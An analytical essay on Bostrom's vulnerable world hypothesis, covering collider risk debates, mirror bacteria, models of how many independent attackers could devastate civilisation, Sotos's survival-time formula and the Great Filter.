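Experts considered each of these unlikely, and Jaffe and colleagues knew of no plausible reason to expect the third or the fourth. They also pointed to the Moon as a natural experiment, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking it for billions of years. They estimated that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on its surface without destroying it.

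This evidence is incomplete because a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would produce a fast-moving strangelet, which might break up before doing any harm, whereas particles in a collider meet head-on and could produce one that is almost at rest. The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore studied cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow, dangerous strangelets from these collisions would eventually end up in stars and destroy them in events resembling supernovae. From the number of supernovae observed, they calculated that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below two in a hundred million.

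But that bound also fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star, yet last long enough to do damage on Earth. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such loopholes and noted that they do not affect the theoretical case for safety. Jaffe and colleagues similarly replied that the loopholes remove some reassurance but do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

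In a later paper, Kent examines how the physicists interpreted their numbers. With six billion people alive, a risk of two in a hundred million means 120 expected deaths. The most cautious lunar bound from Jaffe and colleagues, one in 100,000, means 60,000. These are upper limits, and the real risk could be zero, but Kent argues that they are too high to be reassuring on their own. Dar and his colleagues also claimed that their figure made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a risk of two in a hundred million, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed.

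After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their claim that the cosmic-ray bounds alone were reassuring and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. Kent proposed a far stricter standard. He calculated that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about one in 10¹⁵ per year, even if future generations were given no value.

The calculation from supernovae also shows how the chance of error accumulates. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps. If each has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the calculation was meant to rule out. They also report that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The flaw was that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems,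 because only survivors can look back, as with the unbroken run of white balls from the urn. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

Similar questions came up about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by the laboratory's safety assessment group, finds no risk from strangelets, black holes or other hypothetical products, mainly because cosmic rays have long produced more energetic collisions in nature. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the LHC would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is certain to be much larger than that.

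Ord and colleagues are more impressed by an analysis of black holes that gives no overall probability but uses several arguments, each of which still works if the previous one fails. Its first argument is that any microscopic black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would then have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, with no visible harm. If they also lost their charge, any that could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. There would be a danger only if all three arguments were wrong, which protects against hidden flaws better than a more precise calculation would.

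### Why an accident is not always Type-0

Bostrom does not count every accidental catastrophe as Type-0. Suppose careful calculations had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have preferred humanity to wait. But they feared that Germany had its own bomb project and might not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead with the test. If the atmosphere had then ignited, the catastrophe would have been accidental, but a race between rivals would have helped cause it.

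Bostrom classifies that version of Castle Bravissimo as Type-2a. He counts an accident as Type-0 only if the key actors would have gone ahead even with good coordination, because they expected more good than harm. An agreement between rivals can stop a race that neither side wants, so it could have prevented this accident but not a Type-0 one.

According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway reaction with Hitler. Bostrom suggests that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. A reckless Germany might have justified the Americans in taking the risk, but Germany was perhaps less willing to take it than they supposed.

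Few real accidents would pass Bostrom's test cleanly. He admits that even the strangelet scenario could involve some failure of coordination, because those who fund physics may value curiosity more, and safety less, than the public that pays for it, and countries may build colliders partly for prestige. The test also depends on what a well-coordinated world would have decided, which is hard to judge if, as Kent complained, nobody had agreed beforehand on an acceptable level of risk. Bostrom suggests that a real Type-2a case could be a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer has to choose between launching too early and losing to somebody less careful.

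### Ordinary incentives

Bostrom's main example of Type-2a, "safe first strike", comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilisation. Strategists widely believe that the situation became more stable in the mid-1960s, when both sides acquired a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Missile submarines were particularly useful because they were hard to find.

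Suppose that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and that missile launches had been very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, or at least would have expected to, and the other would have been destroyed. In a crisis, each government would have been afraid to wait. Even if neither wanted a war, a government of normal people might have started one because it expected the other to. Bostrom also imagines technologies that would make conquest highly profitable again, for example by making land or raw materials much more valuable.

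Scholars disagree about how close the Cold War came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the two superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was always very low.

A Type-2a catastrophe may still involve only a few people. In August 1991, the leaders of an attempted coup in Moscow held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. Their power came from seizing control of an arsenal that an enormous state had spent decades building, whereas easy nukes would give small groups destructive power of their own.

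In Type-2b vulnerabilities, no single actor can do serious damage. Bostrom imagines a world in which greenhouse gases warm the climate by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. The warming might have been barely noticeable until it was too late to prevent an abrupt rise. He concedes that civilisation would probably never have arisen on a planet whose climate was so sensitive to carbon dioxide, because levels in the distant past were about ten times today's. A more realistic version would involve industrial chemicals that are rare in nature, such as CFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases as well as a threat to the ozone layer. Industry might have needed far more of them than it did.

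These cases differ from easy nukes in the proportion of people who choose the harmful action. If only one person in a million drove, cars would not warm the planet. If only one government in a million would launch a first strike, a handful of nuclear states would be little cause for alarm. But if one person in a million would use easy nukes, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Type-1 technologies are dangerous because so many people could use them that some will have even very rare motives, while the danger of Type-2 technologies comes from motives that are common.

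### Is Type-0 just Type-1 with nobody to blame?

In a note, Bostrom suggests that Type-0 could be viewed as the limiting case of Type-1. Easy nukes require hundreds of ill-intentioned people to devastate civilisation, and moderately easy bio-doom requires one ill-intentioned team. A Type-0 technology requires no ill-intentioned people, only normally responsible ones who go ahead with using it after an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

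Intentions also vary by degree. The apocalyptic residual includes people who would set off a bomb just to see what happened. An experimenter who knowingly ignores a serious risk is not very different from them, and a careful physicist who overlooks a reaction is only somewhat further from them on the same scale.

The number of ill-intentioned people required falls from hundreds to one to none, and in that respect Type-0 is the limit of Type-1. But a Type-0 technology need not be something a small group could build. Easy nukes and bio-doom are both within reach of small groups, whereas a national laboratory built RHIC. A Type-0 technology could be the most difficult and expensive thing ever built, and it would still be a black ball if switching it on destroyed the planet.

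Intent also changes which remedies work. If nobody had destructive motives, easy nukes would be dangerous only through accidents, but an experiment that unexpectedly created a strangelet would still destroy the Earth. Better policing would not prevent this, because there would be no plot to find. Bostrom notes that leaders with powerful surveillance might become more prone to foolish decisions, which would make Type-0 disasters more likely. More scrutiny helps against a hidden risk, preferably from people with no stake in the experiment, and so does allowing more time before anyone goes ahead.

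Publicity has opposite effects in the two cases. In the world of easy nukes, Szilard cannot explain the danger without revealing how to build the weapon. A physicist who discovers that a planned experiment would destroy the planet can tell everyone involved, and nearly all of them will want to stop. The warning removes the Type-0 vulnerability, but it also reaches people in the apocalyptic residual. They can do little with the information if the experiment needs a giant collider, but if it needs only a workbench, the warning has turned a Type-0 vulnerability into a Type-1. Whether anyone intends the destruction therefore matters, not just how many people could cause it, even though a single discovery can move a technology from one class to the other.

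### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a present-day test of these categories. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a large group of scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* against making one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They feared that immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria would largely fail to recognise such an organism, and that it might therefore infect many kinds of plants and animals and spread with little to stop it.

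If the fear is correct, mirror bacteria that escaped from well-meaning scientists' laboratory could spread just as they would if someone released them on purpose. Before anyone noticed the danger, they looked much like a candidate for Type-0, because responsible scientists were pursuing them for respectable reasons. The warning changed this, because researchers can now decide not to create them if they coordinate well.

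One laboratory might still disagree. Bostrom describes the unilateralist's curse, in which many people share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone. As their number grows, so does the chance that somebody will misjudge the risk and go ahead. A laboratory that made mirror bacteria through such a misjudgement would not belong to the apocalyptic residual, and the result would not be Type-0 either, since a coordinated community would have held back. It might count as Type-2a if the laboratory wanted to be first, but Bostrom meant that type for powerful actors such as states. A small group that is merely mistaken does not fit comfortably into any of his four types.

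The danger from mirror bacteria is uncertain because it rests on predictions about an organism that nobody has ever observed. A flaw in an argument that implies a high risk may well mean that the true risk is lower, which is the reverse of the situation with colliders. But holding back by mistake would be much less serious than going ahead by mistake, since people can make a mirror bacterium later if the fears prove unfounded but may not be able to recall one that has spread.

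Mirror bacteria are currently too difficult for small groups to make. If making them became easy, a small group could deliberately cause the same catastrophe as an accident, and some precautions against accidents would not prevent it. For example, scientists might design a bacterium that could survive only on a nutrient found in the laboratory. This could protect against an accidental escape, but someone who wanted the bacterium to spread would leave that safeguard out.

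## When attacks by individuals add up to devastation

Easy nukes are dangerous because a great many people could use them, but fewer attackers are needed to devastate civilisation if each one does more damage. Bostrom argues that the more destructive a single incident is, the less easy it needs to be to cause one. A technology can therefore be a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes a moderate amount of harm extremely easy to cause, or an extreme amount of harm moderately easy to cause. He counts the destruction of a city as moderate harm.

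In the "very easy nukes" scenario, one person can make a nuclear weapon in an afternoon at the kitchen sink. In the "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a single bulky device of a few kilotons. If they each work 250 days that year, they put in about 2,500 times as much labour for a weapon that is much weaker and harder to move. The "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario also requires five semi-skilled people working for a year, but a single release of their weapon kills billions.

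Bostrom counts the pathogen as a Type-1 vulnerability but doubts that the moderately easy bomb is one. Both take the same effort, so only their destructiveness can explain why he treats them differently. To see how much more destructive the pathogen is, we need to count attacks and deaths.

### Attackers who never meet

A lone bomber who wanted to ruin civilisation would have to build hundreds of bombs and take them to hundreds of cities without getting caught, as Bostrom points out. Hundreds of people who each destroyed one city would do as much damage, and they would need no leader or common plan.

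Working separately also makes attackers harder to stop. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. A conspiracy of 300 people then has about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret. If 300 loners each run the same risk of discovery, the police catch about three of them and the other 297 go ahead.

Attackers who act alone cannot divide up the targets, so their attacks would overlap. If 300 attackers each picked one of 300 cities at random, they would hit only about 190 different cities, and it would take about 690 attackers to hit 90 per cent of the 300. Real attackers would not choose at random. Some would choose famous cities, which would increase the overlap, and others would attack the place where they live, which would reduce it.

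Bostrom writes that the existence of these hundreds of attackers "almost follows from the law of large numbers", because a randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction. The law implies that in a large population, the number of such people will be close to the population multiplied by the average chance. *World Urbanization Prospects 2025*, a summary from the United Nations' population division, puts the world's population at 8.2 billion. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, we should expect 8,200 attackers, give or take a hundred or so. If the chance is one in a billion, we should expect eight. Whether the total is large therefore depends on how big the "appreciable" chance is, which the law of large numbers does not determine.

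Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment could deter. One in a million is a convenient figure for calculation, but he does not present it as a measurement.

### A threshold for direct deaths

The test for whether the attacks kill enough people to count as devastation needs four quantities:

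- *a* is the share of the world's people who have access to the technology, meaning that they could get hold of it and try to use it.
- *m* is the share of those people who are motivated to attack.
- *s* is the share of those attackers who succeed.
- *d* is the average number of deaths per successful attack.

If the world has N people and each attacker strikes once, there will be N × a × m × s successful attacks and N × a × m × s × d deaths. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or 0.15 × N. Because N appears on both sides, it cancels, and direct deaths reach the threshold when

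a × m × s × d ≥ 0.15

Suppose that one person in every million is an attacker, that everyone has access to the technology, and that every attacker succeeds. The attacks then reach the threshold if each kills 150,000 people, because that is 15 per cent of a million, whatever the size of the population. In a world of 8.2 billion people, this means 8,200 attacks and 1.23 billion deaths. If each attack killed 100,000 people instead, the total would be 820 million. That is far more people than any event in history has killed, but at 10 per cent of humanity it is below the threshold.

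The table gives the number of successful attacks that would kill 15 per cent of 8.2 billion people.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successful attacks needed | Successful attackers as a share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,300 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 150,000 | 8,200 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 4.1 million | 300 | 1 in 27 million |
| 100 million | 13 | 1 in 630 million |
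| 1.23 billion | 1 | 1 in 8.2 billion |

Each of the first three quantities is a share of the group before it, so it has to be estimated for that group. If only trained biologists can use a weapon, *m* is the share of biologists who would attack, which may differ from the share of the general public who would. If the people most eager to attack are also the least competent, *s* will be low even though most people could carry out an attack.

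All four quantities would change as the attacks continued. Bostrom expects the first attack to make the option "culturally salient" everywhere, so that people who would never have thought of attacking begin to consider it, which would raise *m*. He also expects people to flee the cities, which would lower *d*, and governments to search homes and set up networks of informants, which would lower *s*. The formula therefore has to use averages over the whole series of attacks. It also has to cover a definite period, because even a very small number of attackers per year adds up over time.

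City size also limits the deaths per attack. Of the 12,000 cities that UN DESA counts, 96 per cent have fewer than a million inhabitants and 81 per cent have fewer than 250,000. Cities hold 45 per cent of the world's people, so the average city has about 310,000. If 8,200 attackers struck different cities at random, they would hit more than two-thirds of the world's cities and would have to kill about half the inhabitants to average 150,000 deaths per attack. A more powerful bomb could kill more people in Jakarta, which has nearly 42 million inhabitants, but it could not kill 150,000 in a city of 100,000.

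### Hundreds of ruined cities

Bostrom expects hundreds of destroyed cities in the world of easy nukes, not thousands. With 300 attacks, each would have to kill about 4.1 million people for the direct deaths to reach 15 per cent of the world's population. The Brookings Institution's *Global Metro Monitor* found that the 300 largest metropolitan economies had 20 per cent of that population in 2014. If they still have that share, they average about 5.5 million people each. The attackers would have to hit each area once and kill three-quarters of its people, including those in the suburbs. Very large hydrogen bombs might come close to this in compact cities, but a bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima would not.

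If each of the 300 attacks instead killed a million people, the direct deaths would come to 300 million, less than 4 per cent of humanity. To reach the threshold, another 930 million people would have to die from fallout, hunger, disease or war, about three for every person killed in the explosions. Bostrom's pessimistic version of the scenario includes such deaths, because societies split into factions and fight nuclear civil wars that cause famine and pestilence. Lone attackers would have started the catastrophe, but many of the killers in those wars would never have attacked a city in peacetime.

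A fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade would also meet the threshold, and a few hundred attacks would come much closer to meeting this criterion than the other. Brookings found that the same 300 metropolitan areas produced nearly half of the world's output in 2014, and *Global Metro Monitor 2018* (Bouchet, Liu and colleagues, 2018) found that their share was still nearly half four years later. Destroying all 300 would immediately cut world output by almost the required amount, and the rest of the world would also lose suppliers, customers, ports and banks.

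This calculation assumes one bomb for each area, which uncoordinated attackers would not manage. If they hit only 190 of the 300 areas, the direct loss would be about 30 per cent of world output. The fall in output also has to last. People can rebuild a city within a decade or two, but few would invest in a new one while anybody could still make a bomb.

In Bostrom's story, much of the economic damage comes from how people and governments respond to the attacks. People abandon the cities, governments confiscate batteries and ban the production of glass, and everyone stops using electricity. A world without electricity would surely produce less than half of today's output, even in regions where no bomb had gone off. He calls this the optimistic scenario, and it could count as devastation even if far fewer than 15 per cent of people died.

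His claim that hundreds of ruined cities would devastate civilisation therefore depends mainly on economic collapse and other indirect harm. This fits his definition, which covers any event "at least as bad as" either loss. An event that killed 10 per cent of humanity and cut output by 40 per cent for a decade might also qualify, although he does not say how to combine the two. But relying on indirect harm makes the classification of easy nukes less certain, because nobody knows how well an economy would function after losing several hundred cities, or how much electricity people would give up to prevent further attacks.

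If one person in a million became an attacker, there would be 8,200 attackers, and only about one in 27 would need to succeed for 300 cities to be destroyed. If devastation required more than 300, the remaining attackers could still destroy many more.

### Five people and a year

If each attack takes a team of five, the number of attacks in the formula has to be divided by five. With one motivated person in a million, there would be at most 1,640 teams.

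Suppose each bulky bomb in the "moderately easy nukes" scenario kills 50,000 people. If all 1,640 teams succeeded, they would kill 82 million people, or 1 per cent of humanity. Measured by direct deaths, the technology falls far short of a black ball, because killing 15 per cent would take 24,600 successful teams, with 123,000 members.

Economic damage could still change this conclusion, since 1,640 nuclear explosions would ruin far more than hundreds of city centres. Moderately easy nukes are a grey ball only if most of these teams never form or never finish their bomb, which there is good reason to expect. Someone whose motives are shared by one person in a million will struggle to find four partners, and risks exposing the plot each time he approaches a stranger. The team must then avoid discovery for a year and transport a heavy device. If one team in 20 succeeded, the 82 explosions would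 kill about 4 million people, a disaster that civilisation would probably survive.

Bostrom singles out groups like the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 and al-Qaeda in 2001, perhaps because an existing organisation has already recruited its members. Both groups tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

If the same 1,640 teams had the pathogen from bio-doom instead, and only one in 500 succeeded, we should expect about three successes. Three of the small bombs would kill about 150,000 people, but a single release of the pathogen would kill billions, well over the threshold. The other two releases would hardly change the outcome.

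With a weapon like this, the only thing that matters is whether anyone succeeds at all. If we expect λ successful uses, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)

If one success is enough to cause devastation and the expected number of successes is one, the chance of devastation is 63 per cent, because in more than a third of cases nobody succeeds and in others two or more people do. The chance rises to 86 per cent with two expected successes and 95 per cent with three. Bostrom does not say what probability he means by "extremely likely", but 95 per cent seems a reasonable reading. Three successes among 8.2 billion people is one for every 2.7 billion, whereas devastation with bombs that each kill 150,000 would take one successful attack for every million people.

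With the pathogen, population size matters too. If the world had ten times as many people, with the same shares able, willing and competent to attack, city bombs would still kill the same share of the population. But we would expect ten times as many releases of the pathogen, and a single release is enough to cause devastation. Population growth alone could therefore turn an unlikely release into an almost certain one.

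*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a model of this second kind. Its two parameters describe how widely available a civilisation-ending technology is, and the psychology and social circumstances of those who have it. The model treats the possible users as independent and stops the first time one of them acts. This suits bio-doom but would be misleading for easy nukes, where the first use destroys one city and civilisation survives.

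The independence assumption can fail badly when all the attackers rely on the same recipe. Suppose there is an even chance that the recipe doesn't work for anyone, and that if it does work, the expected number of successes is six. The average is still three, but the chance of devastation falls from 95 per cent to about 50. Having more attackers makes it more likely that at least one is competent and determined, but it doesn't make a mistaken recipe work.

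*Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Bostrom's paper, explains his trade-off in terms of expected harm, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. On this reading, bio-doom is less likely than very easy nukes, but its greater severity compensates. Expected harm is a good approximation when there are thousands of separate attacks, because the total will be close to the average, but it can mislead when everything depends on one event. A weapon with a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll, 1.23 billion, as 8,200 certain attacks that each kill 150,000 people. The attacks make devastation certain, whereas the weapon will probably never kill anyone, so it is not a Type-1 vulnerability on Bostrom's definition, even though someone might reasonably fear it more.

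### Halving the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual, and so the number of attackers, would more plausibly cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5 or 10 per cent than by half. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. He suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that needing between one and ten attackers is about as likely as needing between 100 and 1,000.

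Suppose there are 1,000 people who would successfully use the technology, and that the number needed for devastation lies somewhere between one and 1,000. Halving the number of attackers to 500 prevents devastation only if the number needed is more than 500. If it is 20, or 300, there are still enough. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 500 to 1,000 is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, of one tenfold step. If the possibilities cover k such steps, then

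reduction in risk = 0.301 / k

The reduction is about 10 per cent with three steps, as in this example, and about 5 per cent with six, so Bostrom's figures correspond to a range of three to six orders of magnitude. Even cutting the number of attackers by 90 per cent would reduce the risk by only a third with three steps, or a sixth with six.

This argument does not depend on individuals who could each cause devastation alone, as Bostrom and van der Merwe's popular version does. Halving the number of attackers from 1,000 to 500 does not prevent devastation if 300 are enough to cause it, just as it would not if one were enough.

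However, the 5 to 10 per cent figure depends on the range of possibilities, and Bostrom's own numbers are not entirely consistent. He illustrates the range with technologies that let an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. With the least destructive of these, it would take 1,230 successful attacks to reach the threshold. If one person in a million attacked and all succeeded, there would be 8,200 attacks. Halving that would leave 4,100, still enough to reach the threshold with any technology in the range, so the risk would not fall at all. It would fall by about 8 per cent only if there were somewhat fewer successful attackers, for instance 1,000, because many people lack access or fail.

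The even spread is also questionable because it makes a technology that needs fewer than ten attackers as likely as one that needs several hundred. Arguably, extremely destructive weapons should be rarer because they are harder to create. If there were a 70 per cent chance that the number of attackers needed was in the highest tenfold step, halving the number of attackers would cut the risk by about 21 per cent.

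Whatever the spread, this measure counts only whether civilisation crosses the threshold, not how many people die. Suppose 16,400 attackers would each kill 150,000 people. Halving their number would cut deaths from 30 per cent of humanity to 15 per cent, which still counts as devastation. The measured benefit would be zero, even though 1.23 billion lives would be saved. With a grey ball such as moderately easy nukes, halving the number of attacks would also roughly halve the deaths. The argument that reducing the number of attackers does little good applies to the chance of devastation, and most strongly to weapons that need only a few attackers.

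Bostrom uses the argument to show that changing people's motives is an unpromising defence, but the same arithmetic applies to the other factors. Halving the share of people with access, or the share of attackers who succeed, reduces the number of successful attacks by as much as halving the share who are motivated. If halving the motivated share would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, so would a licensing scheme that kept the technology from half of its potential users, or a police force that stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

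## How a small yearly chance of disaster grows over time

If one successful attack would end civilisation, the danger depends on the expected number of successful attacks, which grows for as long as the technology exists. Disaster can become almost certain over a few thousand years even if the risk in any one year is too small to notice.

### Sotos's model

John Sotos calculated how fast this happens in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Suppose that E people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same small chance P of doing it in any given year. Civilisation survives the year only if none of them does, which has a probability of (1 − P)^E. To survive y years, it has to be equally lucky y times in a row:

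chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(Ey) ≈ e^(−E × P × y)

The median survival time is the point at which this chance falls to one half:

median ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

The mean lifetime is somewhat longer, 1 / (E × P), because a few lucky civilisations last much longer than the rest. When E × P is small, it is also the hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet.

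Nobody knows how many people could design a pathogen that would end civilisation, or whether anyone could. As a proxy for this number, E, Sotos used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found about 180,000 authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques. This count measures experience with certain methods, not the ability to end civilisation. It may include authors who contributed only the statistics and miss skilled technicians who have published nothing.

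With E at 180,000, the results depend entirely on P.

| Yearly chance per person (P) | Hazard rate per year | Median survival | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 39 years | 17% | 1 in 66 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.18% | 390 years | 84% | 17% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.018% | 3,900 years | 98% | 84% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.000018% | 3.9 million years | Over 99.99% | 99.98% |

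Sotos predicts that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. If 180,000 people are able to end civilisation, P, the yearly chance that each one attacks, must be greater than about one in 260 million for the median to fall below 1,000 years. It is hard to see what evidence could establish that P is this high. If P is one in ten million, we should expect one attack every 56 years, and if it is one in a billion, one every 5,600 years. Even if all 180,000 people had been able to end civilisation for the past 40 years, a P of one in ten million would still have given it a 49 per cent chance of surviving until now. The absence of an attack in that time therefore does little to rule out either value.

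### What "invariably" means without a deadline

In every row of the table, the chance of survival eventually falls towards zero, as it does for any constant hazard rate above zero, however small. If one person can end civilisation, and the yearly chance of that happening stays constant and above zero, the probability of destruction therefore approaches one over time.

That seems to settle whether small-actor capability makes a technology a black ball, but only because it uses "invariably" in a very weak sense. When P is one in a trillion, the median survival time is more than ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. In the same sense, a species that faced a constant one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fatal asteroid strike would "invariably" die out, even if it never invented anything.

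Bostrom's hypothesis is that certain capabilities make devastation extremely likely, but it includes no deadline, and we need one to classify a technology. If "extremely likely" means 95 per cent, the hazard rate has to be at least 3 per cent a year for a deadline of a century, or 0.3 per cent a year for a deadline of 1,000 years. A technology with a P of one in 100 million would have about a 16 per cent chance of destroying civilisation within a century and a 97 per cent chance within 2,000 years, so it would be a black ball only under the longer deadline.

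A deadline of a century or two seems more useful, since hardly anyone would expect the semi-anarchic default condition to last for 2,000 years.

Even without a deadline, the result does not apply to weapons that destroy one city at a time, because civilisation can recover between attacks. If 1,230 attacks that each killed a million people were spread evenly over 10,000 years, one would happen every eight years. That would be terrible, but it would not devastate civilisation in Bostrom's sense.

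### Failed attempts and attackers who cooperate

Sotos's model assumes that every use of the technology succeeds. The formula also works without this assumption if P is the chance that a person both tries and succeeds. But estimating P from the number of people who might want to try gives too high a figure. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, the median would rise from 39 years to 3,900.

Some attempts would probably fail. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, argue that natural epidemics limit themselves, because a pathogen spreads less easily as the population of hosts shrinks. For this reason, they think even a deadlier version of an existing human virus would probably leave survivors, though an engineered one that also infected other species might not. However, Sotos's argument requires only the end of technological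 civilisation, which a plague could cause while leaving many people alive.

The model also treats the actors as independent. If they attacked in groups of ten, the median would rise from 39 years to about 390. Attempts might also come in clusters, perhaps during wars. For a given average number of attempts, clustering improves the odds of survival, because more years pass without any attempt and civilisation can end only once. But if failed attacks inspire imitators, the average also rises, and the model may underestimate the risk.

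### Variation in P

The 180,000 scientists would not all be equally likely to end the world. Sotos claims that variation in P lowers the chance of survival, which is correct when P varies among people within one civilisation. If two people each have a 50 per cent chance of acting, the chance that neither does is 25 per cent. If one has a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, the average is the same, but the chance that neither acts falls to 9 per cent.

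With realistic values, differences between people have almost no effect. Suppose 18 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a disaster and the other 179,982 have none. The average is still one in ten million, and the chance of getting through the year without a disaster is 98.215 per cent, compared with 98.216 per cent if everyone had the same chance of causing one.

Uncertainty about P for the civilisation as a whole has the opposite effect, which can be very large. Suppose everyone in a civilisation has the same P, and we think it is equally likely to be one in a billion or 199 in a billion. The average is again one in ten million. If we knew that P was exactly one in ten million, the chance of surviving a century would be 17 per cent. But the chance is 98 per cent if the low value is right and 3 per cent if the high one is, so the average is about 50 per cent. Over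 1,000 years, the chance is 42 per cent with this uncertainty and one in 66 million without it.

When P is uncertain, putting its average value into Sotos's formula gives too gloomy a forecast, possibly by a very wide margin. The uncertainty doesn't make anyone safer, but it affects the forecast because survival falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the hazard rises. Doubling the hazard barely changes the chance of survival for a civilisation that is already almost certain to perish, while a very low hazard raises that chance a great deal.

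### Hazards that rise and fall

The number of people able to end civilisation (E) and the yearly chance that each of them does so (P) are unlikely to stay constant for centuries. E will grow if the technology becomes easier to use. If P is one in a billion and E stays at 180,000, the median time until civilisation ends is 3,900 years. If E instead doubles every ten years, the median is 81 years. By then 48 million people would be able to end civilisation, which is under 1 per cent of the world's population.

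A falling hazard can have an even greater effect, because destruction may no longer be almost certain at all. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 20 years, because of better defences or for any other reason. What matters is the total hazard over all future time, which in this case is finite:

total hazard = 0.01 × 20 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29

chance of surviving forever = e^(−0.29) ≈ 75 per cent

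Nearly all of the danger comes in the first century. The chance of surviving that century is about 76 per cent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is less than one percentage point lower. If the hazard had stayed at 1 per cent a year, civilisation would have had a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 20,000 of lasting a millennium.

The hazard has to fall fast enough, though. Suppose it again starts at 1 per cent, but falls to half of that after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60, and so on. The total hazard then grows very slowly but without limit, so the chance of survival still tends to zero. It is 46 per cent after 1,000 years and 11 per cent after a million.

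No one can promise that a hazard will keep halving forever, but a long decline would help even if it eventually stopped. After ten halvings, or 200 years, the rate would be about one in 100,000 per year. If it then stopped falling, the median survival time from that point would be about 71,000 years. Destruction would again be almost certain eventually, but the civilisation would have far longer to work on the problem than one with 39 years.

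### The Great Filter

Sotos also offers his model as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations when they could have arisen in so many places. The galaxy has around 100 billion stars, and many planets are much older than the Earth. Bostrom (2008) estimates in *Where Are They?* that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years.

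Hanson (1998) concluded in *The Great Filter* that at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads across the stars must be extremely improbable. He lists nine stages, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction, animals with big brains, our own present stage and a final explosion of colonisation. If the improbable step came early, we have already been lucky. If it lies between us and colonisation, something stops nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage, and one possible cause is a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

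Bostrom argues that a technology can be the filter only if virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations discover it and discovering it almost always leads to existential disaster. He doubts that asteroid strikes could be the filter, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them, and a single survivor could fill the galaxy. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of proposed solutions, requires less. It says that self-destruction, including by bioterrorism, could explain why we have found no other civilisations if it happens to most technological societies. But if a million such societies had arisen and 99 per cent had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left.

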